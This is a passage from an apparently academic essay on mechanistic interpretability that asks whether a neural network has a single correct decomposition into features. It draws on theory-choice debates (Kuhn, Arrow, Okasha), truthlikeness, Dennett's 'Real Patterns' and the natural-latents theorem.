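The monist can reasonably reply that we should compare dictionaries in the limit of zero error, where the choice of tolerance no longer matters. B's total stays exactly 40 bits lower at any tolerance below 0.05, because tightening the tolerance within that range adds the same amount to both totals.

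This settles the order of A and B but leaves other choices open. The colleague also needs the dictionary. If B's dictionary takes a million more bits to send than A's, B's saving of 40 bits per activation makes up for that after 25,000 activations, so B is better only for texts with more activations than that. The number of bits needed to name the latents also depends on the code. If all names are the same length, each latent in a dictionary of 16,384 needs a 14-bit name. But if one latent accounts for a quarter of all uses, a different code can give it a 2-bit name.

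A more basic problem is that description length depends on variance, regardless of how the network uses it. A code that tolerates equal error in every dimension uses as many bits to correct an error in the J-space, which strongly affects a model's reports, as to correct an equally large error that doesn't affect the output. One could instead set the tolerance by the effect on the output, but then one must again choose between the mean and the worst effect.

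### Combining criteria

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in choosing between theories. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by several criteria, including accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that there is no unique procedure for combining them. Two scientists can agree on how well each theory meets each criterion and still rationally prefer different theories. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, compares this to an election where the criteria are voters and the theories are candidates.

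The comparison carries over to decompositions. Suppose three criteria rank X, Y and Z as follows:

| | Reconstruction | Interventions | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Middle | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so a majority vote produces no winner.

Other voting rules have problems of their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed four conditions for a reasonable rule, and Okasha argues that all four make sense for theories:

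- The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every criterion ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule based only on rankings can meet all four conditions. His theorem implies that there are no acceptable procedures, whereas Kuhn thought there were too many.

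A monist might be willing to give up the last condition and rank decompositions by faithfulness, using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha considers a similar rule that ranks scientific theories first by their fit with the data. He objects that the best-fitting theory may be fitting noise in the data. This is less of a problem for networks because researchers can measure their activations exactly. But exact ties are rare, so simplicity would almost never affect the result, and the full arithmetic trace would win.

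The obvious fix, choosing the simpler decomposition when two scores are too close to tell apart, can also produce a cycle. If the decompositions that scored 0.86, 0.83 and 0.80 get simpler as their scores fall, the second beats the first because it is simpler and their scores are indistinguishable. The third beats the second for the same reason, but the first beats the third because its score is clearly higher.

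It is also unclear which measure of faithfulness should take priority. Okasha points out that we can always make an ambiguous criterion precise by splitting it into several, but that we then have more criteria to weigh. "Faithfulness" splits into reconstruction, intervention accuracy and the other measures that give conflicting results in SAEBench.

Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, but a rule can meet versions of all four conditions if it also uses how much better one candidate is than another. This requires some way of comparing gains on one criterion with losses on another. Accuracy and simplicity can be compared by percentage change, even without a shared unit, if each has a natural zero and no negative values.

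FVU and bits both qualify, so one could multiply them and rank the dictionary with the lowest product first. In the example above, A scores $0.20 \times 60 = 12$ and B scores $0.05 \times 120 = 6$, so B wins. But a researcher who cares more about simplicity could multiply FVU by the square of the bits, which gives 720 for both, a tie. If the bits are cubed instead, A wins. All three rules meet Sen's versions of the conditions. Okasha reaches the same conclusion about theories. The extra information avoids Arrow's problem but leaves Kuhn's, which is that many procedures are acceptable and there is no way to choose among them.

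Adding up bits belongs to this family of rules. Okasha notes that Bayesians rank hypotheses by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of two message lengths. Bayesians have arguments for weighting the two equally, while no one has such arguments for using the cube of the bits. But Bayesians still need a prior, just as the sender needs a code.

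Okasha's critics dispute how often Sen's solution can be used. Stegenga argues in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to Okasha's paper of the same main title, that criteria are rarely comparable in the way the solution requires. Okasha (2015) answers in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality* that he claimed only that the solution works in some cases. Decompositions seem to be a favourable case for it, since most of the measures are numerical.

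In the same article, Okasha discusses another objection, that a theory's simplicity could not have been different. If so, there is no reason to require a rule that works for every possible ranking, and Arrow's proof depends on that requirement. The same might hold for decompositions, since a dictionary would have the same number of latents whatever the network did. However, a monist needs exactly one acceptable rule, and avoiding the impossibility in this way would not reduce the number to one.

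*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes grading theories on a shared verbal scale instead of ranking them. An FVU of 0.05 might count as "good" and one of 0.20 as "fair", with similar grades for simplicity. Researchers could probably agree on such grades more easily than on an exact weighting, but they would still have to choose the cutoffs. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific rationality by degrees*, argue that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of science only if rationality is all-or-nothing. A rule that breaks one of the conditions only occasionally may be good enough for choosing a dictionary, but the choice would still not be a discovery about the network.

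Combining the criteria is not a problem if one decomposition beats its rivals on every criterion, because Arrow's second condition and any weighting that counts every criterion both rank it first. Such a decomposition would be strong evidence for monism if it also beat rivals that weren't designed to do badly. None of the designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested comes first on all eight metrics.

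## Can the claim of one correct decomposition allow for error?

If every decomposition on offer is imperfect, monists need a weaker claim than that exactly one of them matches the network. It isn't enough that one scores highest, because almost any measure will produce a highest score. Five other claims might do:

- As decompositions improve, they converge on a single limit.
- Only one passes some threshold of faithfulness.
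- One wins by a wide margin on every reasonable measure.
- All the near-best decompositions share a core, and the core is what is real.
- The near-best decompositions translate into one another, so they don't really disagree.

### Converging on one limit

If decompositions converge, any two with small enough errors must closely resemble each other. None of the decompositions found so far has to be correct, because they can all approximate one that nobody has found yet.

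Convergence is the claim that decompositions with small enough error resemble each other. Two incompatible decompositions with zero error would be a counterexample, because both have small error by any standard. Convergence therefore requires that at most one decomposition is perfect, so a monist can't use it to defend the view that there is one correct decomposition if two incompatible ones are perfect.

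Falling error doesn't show that the parts are converging, either. Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle, with all times equally common. A dictionary that uses one latent at a time has the lowest error when its directions are evenly spaced around the circle. Its FVU is 5% with 8 directions, 1.3% with 16 and 0.3% with 32. But however many directions there are, rotating them all by the same angle gives another dictionary with exactly the same error. The dictionaries converge on the circle, which is not a list of directions. A monist can accept this and call the circle the correct part.

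The claim also needs a limit on complexity to exclude the full arithmetic trace. With a limit, the error may stop falling before it reaches zero, and the best decomposition may depend on the limit.

The evidence so far is discouraging for the claim that a network has one correct decomposition. Wide SAEs trained from different seeds share a smaller fraction of their features than narrow ones do, and weight decompositions keep roughly the same number of parts while the parts change. But all of these decompositions still have substantial errors, so they might start to converge only at a level of accuracy that nobody has reached.

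Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks' representations become more similar as the networks get larger and predict better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the networks are converging on the true structure of whatever generates their data. This would make it less likely that each network's features are an accident of training. But similarity between networks doesn't determine how to decompose any one of them. Even if two networks had identical activations, researchers would still face the same choice of axes for both.

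### Passing a threshold

Let $F(D)$ be the faithfulness score of decomposition $D$, and let $S_t$ be the set of decompositions that score at least $t$. Lowering the threshold can only add members:

$$t' < t \quad\Rightarrow\quad S_t \subseteq S_{t'}$$

Suppose four incompatible decompositions score 1.00, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.85. Only one passes at a threshold of 1.00, but three pass at 0.90. So a decomposition can be the only correct one under a strict standard and one of several under a standard that allows for error. In the experiments with GPT-2 small and logical expressions, for example, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs when IIA had to be 100%, but every candidate covered all of them at 80%.

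Allowing for error can't break a tie between mappings that score perfectly, because they also pass every lower threshold. The XOR networks with thousands of perfect mappings have at least as many that score above 0.9.

If only one decomposition passes at a threshold of 0.80, then at most one passes at any higher threshold. The monist can therefore aim to show uniqueness at a low threshold, which is a stronger result than uniqueness at a high one.

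The monist also needs a reason for the threshold. If the two best decompositions score 0.92 and 0.89, a threshold of 0.90 admits only one, but if it was chosen after seeing the scores, it only restates which decomposition scored higher. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system may need a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. Thresholds based on these purposes may not single out one decomposition, since neither would pass if the guarantee required 0.99, and both would pass if steering required 0.80.

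Near-copies cause another problem. Turning a dictionary's directions by a hundredth of a degree hardly changes its score, so any dictionary that passes with some margin has infinitely many near-copies that also pass. Counting near-copies as one decomposition can group conflicting dictionaries together, because a series of tiny changes can add up to a large one. For example, the dictionaries for words starting with S form a series from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$ in which neighbours are nearly identical but the two ends conflict, so grouping near-copies step by step would put both ends in the same group.

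### Winning by a wide margin

When people call an imperfect decomposition basically right, they probably mean roughly that it beats every incompatible rival by a wide margin on every reasonable measure. A pluralist would struggle to explain away such a decomposition. Researchers haven't found one for a language model, since the ranking of SAE designs changes from metric to metric.

Whether a margin is "wide" depends on how one expresses the scores. An accuracy of 99% is only one percentage point above 98%, but it means half as many errors. Which measures count as "reasonable" matters even more, because adding a measure can only make it harder for one decomposition to win on all of them.

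A result in the philosophy of science shows what happens if the list is too long. Karl Popper proposed in 1960 that a theory A is closer to the truth than a theory B if A implies every truth that B implies and B implies every falsehood that A implies. In addition, A must imply a truth that B does not, or B must imply a falsehood that A does not. Miller (1977), in *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance*, recalls the proof that under this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory.

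The proof is short. Let $f$ be a falsehood that A implies.

- Suppose A implies a truth $t$ that B doesn't. Then A also implies "$f$ and $t$", which is false and which B doesn't imply.
- Suppose B implies a falsehood $g$ that A doesn't. Then B also implies "if $f$ then $g$". This counts as true because $f$ is false. A doesn't imply it, because together with $f$ it would give $g$.

Either way, A is better than B in one respect and worse in another. The same holds for decompositions if we treat each one as a set of statements about a network. An imperfect decomposition can't beat another imperfect one on every statement that follows from them, so the monist has to say which statements count in the comparison.

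### Closeness depends on the variables

Even so, many people feel that some false theories are closer to the truth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) starts from this intuition. Counting errors is one obvious way to make it precise, but the count depends on which variables one uses.

Suppose that on some input a network has three binary variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, all equal to 1. Decomposition A gets one of them wrong, and decomposition B gets all three wrong. We can also describe the same states by $x$, whether $x$ equals $y$, and whether $x$ equals $z$:

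| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | $x$ equals $y$? | $x$ equals $z$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition A | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Decomposition B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

In terms of $x$, $y$ and $z$, A has one error and B has three. In terms of $x$ and the two comparisons, A has three errors and B has one. Both descriptions are complete, because anyone who knows $x$ and whether it equals $y$ can work out $y$.

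David Miller made this argument about scientific theories in 1974. According to Britton's *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, it shows that rankings by closeness to the truth depend on the choice of language and are therefore not objective. The argument is especially awkward for a monist who allows for error, because the reversal affects only comparisons between imperfect decompositions. A decomposition with no errors has none in any set of variables, so the reversal can't affect exact monism.

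One reply is that some variables are better than others. Eric Barnes looked for a solution in what people can know, but Britton argues that this can't work without a metaphysical account of when two properties are the same. In a network, the monist can point to what later layers read. If one later neuron depends only on $x$, another only on $y$ and a third only on $z$, there is more reason to treat $x$, $y$ and $z$ as the network's own variables than to treat the comparisons that way. This is a good answer when later layers read the variables separately, but it doesn't settle the question when they read mixtures. It also has limited practical use, since a researcher who already knew the network's variables would have little need to rank A against B.

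Another reply is to ignore near misses and count only the cases where a decomposition gets the whole state right. That count is the same in both sets of variables, and A and B both fail in the example. But a decomposition that is always slightly wrong then scores no better than one that is always badly wrong.

For numerical variables, one can also correct for how the variables vary together. Suppose A's errors in $x$ and $y$ are (1, 1) and B's are (1, 0). The squared errors are 2 and 1, so B is closer. In terms of $x$ and $y - x$, the errors become (1, 0) for A and (1, −1) for B, and A is closer. The correction divides out the variables' covariance:

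$$d^2 = e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e$$

Here $e$ is the vector of errors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the variables. This distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of variables. If $x$ and $y$ are independent with variance 1, the squared distances are 2 for A and 1 for B in both descriptions.

This correction stops the ranking from depending on the choice of variables, but the ranking still depends on the choice of inputs, because the covariance does. If $x$ and $y$ still have variance 1 but their correlation is 0.9, A's squared distance is about 1.05 and B's is about 5.3, so A is now closer.

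### Two patterns in the same data

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) argues that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. His main topic is whether people really have beliefs, but he begins with pictures made of dots. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots, which alternate between ten black and ten white to form vertical bars, with some dots changed at random. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer, unless too many dots have been changed. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description.

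Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and expects fewer. Both can get rich. In one picture, for example, listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits if Jones's pattern is wrong about 25% of the dots, and about 258 bits if Brown's is wrong about 5%. If stating Jones's pattern takes 20 bits and stating Brown's takes 492, each total is 750 bits, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test and equally efficient.

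A monist has a good answer to this example. Brown has found structure in what Jones treats as noise, so their patterns needn't conflict. With more data, Brown's total description also becomes shorter than Jones's, because he has to state his pattern only once. For 9,000 dots, Jones needs about 7,320 bits and Brown about 3,070.

In a harder case from Dennett, Jones and Brown now interpret the beliefs of one person, Ella. They agree on most of what she'll do but disagree about some decisions, including momentous ones. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can use the other's successes to improve his own interpretation. Dennett holds that there might then be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes Ella's real beliefs. Jones and Brown would also disagree about which parts of her behaviour are pattern and which are noise.

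Something similar could happen with decompositions. Suppose A and B are both right on 80 of 100 interventions, only A is right on 8, only B is right on 8, and both are wrong on 4. Each scores 88%. If the 8 that only A gets right are all on short inputs and the 8 that only B gets right are all on long ones, a decomposition that uses A for short inputs and B for long ones scores 96%, and there is no reason to keep the originals. Dennett's argument applies if no simple rule separates these two groups of 8. A network is deterministic, so some rule always separates them, but it may be no simpler than a list of the cases.

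Dennett also mentions a case closer to neural networks. Two people agree exactly on what a device will do but interpret it as different Turing machines, which are abstract computers. On each interpretation the device sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which events are errors. Dennett thinks there is no answer to the question of which machine the device really is.

The opposing view, which Dennett attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that a noisy pattern is real only if a hidden process produces it cleanly and something else adds the noise. Dennett made his bars this way, with a program that produces perfect bars and then adds noise. If a network works like that program, monism can easily allow for error, because the correct decomposition is the clean process and the shortfall in faithfulness comes from whatever is added to it.

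But a process without clean bars can produce similar pictures. Dennett made another set by scattering black dots more densely around five centres, then repeatedly recolouring small groups of dots to match each group's majority, which gradually produced sharp edges. Training might likewise produce something that resembles an algorithm without containing an exact copy of it. The AND network with an IIA of 81.25% is an example, because its hidden neurons mix the two inputs.

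Unlike Jones and Brown, researchers can look inside a network to see which kind of process it contains, and this gives the monist an advantage. Dennett accepts that one can often tell the two kinds of picture apart, for instance because the second kind has more edges out of place, but he replies that it can still be rational to describe both as bars. That is a good reason to use the description, but it doesn't show that the description is equally true of both processes.

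Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist test than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. For a decomposition, the interpretation is the alignment map, so the test counts against algorithms that fit only under a very elaborate map. It would help to exclude spurious matches, but it can't settle whether reading A or reading B of the XOR subnetwork is correct, because each needs only one cut-off per neuron.

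### A shared core

A monist might give up on finding one best decomposition and claim only what the near-best ones have in common. Suppose the decompositions that scored 1.00, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.85 have the parts {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e}, {a, b, f} and {g, h}:

| Threshold for "near-best" | Decompositions that pass | Parts they all share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 0.95 | 2 | a, b, c |
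| 0.90 | 3 | a, b |
| 0.85 | 4 | None |

As the threshold falls, the core can shrink but not grow. The monist still has to choose a threshold, but a bad choice matters less because it makes the core larger or smaller instead of replacing one decomposition with another. Unlike the threshold claim, the claim about the core can also hold when decompositions tie exactly, if they share some parts.

It has better empirical support than the claims about convergence, thresholds and margins. Many of the latents in the GPT-2 SAEs recurred with nearly every seed. But that experiment varied only the seed. A dictionary of a different width or design could score about as well without some of those latents.

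A core also isn't a complete decomposition. If the network's output depends on a, b and either c or e, then a and b alone don't explain it. The monist would be right about a and b, and the pluralist would be right about the rest.

Comparing lists of parts can understate what decompositions have in common. Readings A and B of the XOR subnetwork assign different gates to both P and Q, so they share neither part. But under either reading, on ordinary inputs, you can tell from the values of P and Q together how many inputs are 1, though the two readings divide this information differently between P and Q.

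### Translating one decomposition into another

If the near-best decompositions carry the same information, perhaps they don't disagree. Donald Davidson, whom Dennett quotes, compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, on which 32 and 0 degrees are the same temperature. Dennett calls the analogy flawed because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, while the two temperature scales never do.

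Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when translation is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains them with a latent, which here means any unobserved variable and not just a unit in a sparse dictionary. Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. The theorem involves three conditions:

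- Agreement: both models give the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Mediation: once we know a model's latent, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone determines the latent, and so does $X_2$ alone.

A latent that meets the last two conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an approximate example. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be determined from any moderately large chunk, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

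Given agreement and mediation for both models, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her latent is natural. Bob's latent contains all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. If each observation alone determines Alice's latent, then her latent is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent determines it too. This redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since both choices satisfy mediation. Alice's guarantee has to cover both, so each observation must determine her latent.

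The result also holds approximately:

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's latent once we know Bob's. On the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is a KL divergence that measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation. The redundancy error $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing one of the observations.

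Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Bob's latent is the bias, which satisfies mediation exactly. Alice's is the median of the first batch, which indicates whether most flips came up heads. The second batch usually has the same median, but it leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines Alice's latent to within about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but loose.

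If Alice's and Bob's latents are both approximately natural, each approximately determines the other. This gives the monist a precise version of the claim that near-best decompositions are translations of one another. The error bound applies directly to every pair of natural latents, so errors don't build up along a chain of translations.

The theorem also makes the shared core precise. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each consist of the language of a text plus a different unrelated detail. One model could use all of $X_1$ as its latent and another all of $X_2$. Neither latent determines the other, but both determine the language. The language is a natural latent, and every latent that satisfies mediation must determine it.

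One could apply this to a network by treating the activations at two places as the observations and each decomposition's variables as latents. The guarantee then holds, but it is limited.

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two places each store one bit. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two agree 90% of the time. Either bit satisfies mediation exactly, but knowing one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem's bound is 0.94 bits for a 1-bit variable, so it guarantees almost nothing. No non-trivial variable can be read from both places without error, so exact decompositions based on the two bits needn't share any core.

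The bound is also weak for rare features. If a feature occurs on 1% of inputs, the total uncertainty about whether it is present is only about 0.08 bits. An error bound of 0.12 bits is larger than that, though it is useful for a variable with two equally common values. Most SAE latents are rarely active, so a guarantee about them would need much smaller errors. Wentworth and Lorell also note that their bound gets worse with more observations, though grouping many observations into two large sets helps.

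The choice of observations also matters. If the second observation is a layer that the network computes entirely from the first, the natural latent is that layer's whole activation, which meets every condition exactly but explains nothing. Two observations that the network doesn't compute from each other, such as two distant passages in a text, are more promising.

The most serious limitation is that translation preserves information but not the division into parts. The tilted and straightened coordinates of the small AND network determine each other exactly, and so do the absorbed and unabsorbed dictionaries. A monist can preserve uniqueness by counting each pair as one decomposition, but this abandons the question of how the network is divided.

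Some decompositions also translate perfectly into each other on ordinary inputs and still conflict. When exactly one input of the XOR subnetwork is 1, reading A gives P and Q the values 1 and 0, and reading B gives them 0 and 1. The readings agree in the other ordinary cases, so swapping these two pairs of values translates one reading into the other. But the readings predict different outputs when an experimenter sets P to the activation it has when both inputs are 1, while both inputs are actually 0. Translation removes a disagreement about causes only if it also works for interventions, and a theorem about the probabilities of ordinary observations doesn't guarantee that.

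### A well-defined degree and a unique best

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanatory faithfulness is well defined. They define it as how closely the activations an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's real activations over some set of inputs. The explanation must be detailed enough to run like a program, and its stages must correspond to the network's layers.

This measure gives a definite number only after someone decides how to compare activations and combine layers. Suppose one explanation has an error of 0.10 at the first layer and 0.30 at the second, while another has an error of 0.22 at both. The first has the lower average error, and the second has the lower maximum. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own view, the interpreter makes that choice.

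Even if every explanation has a definite score, two can tie for the best. Ties are easy to produce when the score measures how well predicted activations match the network's at each layer, because it ignores the parts each explanation uses to predict them. The absorbed and unabsorbed dictionaries predict the same activations, so both score perfectly, as does the full arithmetic trace.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe explanatory faithfulness as a match with the network's idealised explanation, the ur-explanation. On this version, two explanations that predict the same activations could differ in faithfulness, because only one might use the right structures. But whether there is a single best match then depends on whether the ur-explanation is unique. In the appendix they refer to for this, they give the no-miracles argument and then state that ur-explanations are unique, which doesn't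 follow.

The monist can distinguish the ur-explanation, which belongs to the network, from the best explanation for a person, which depends on what that person already understands and wants to do. A network could therefore have one correct decomposition even if people need different explanations of it, just as a coastline has one shape even though sailors and hikers need different maps.

A network could have one correct decomposition even if the best available ones are tied. The circle for the time of day is a single structure, but infinitely many dictionaries with eight directions describe it equally well. One available decomposition can also rank first when the network has no single correct one. For example, if several SAEs are trained on a network with random weights, one of them has to come first. So whether the best available decompositions are tied doesn't settle whether monism is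 true of the network.

For the same reason, the monist can't identify the network's own decomposition just by ranking explanations more carefully. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation at maximal precision would include a lot of noise. To separate noise from structure without appealing to anyone's purposes, researchers need evidence about how the network uses its activations. The experiment on the word "short" provided some of this evidence, but only for one feature that the researchers already knew how to look for. Nobody has gathered it for all the features of a language model.
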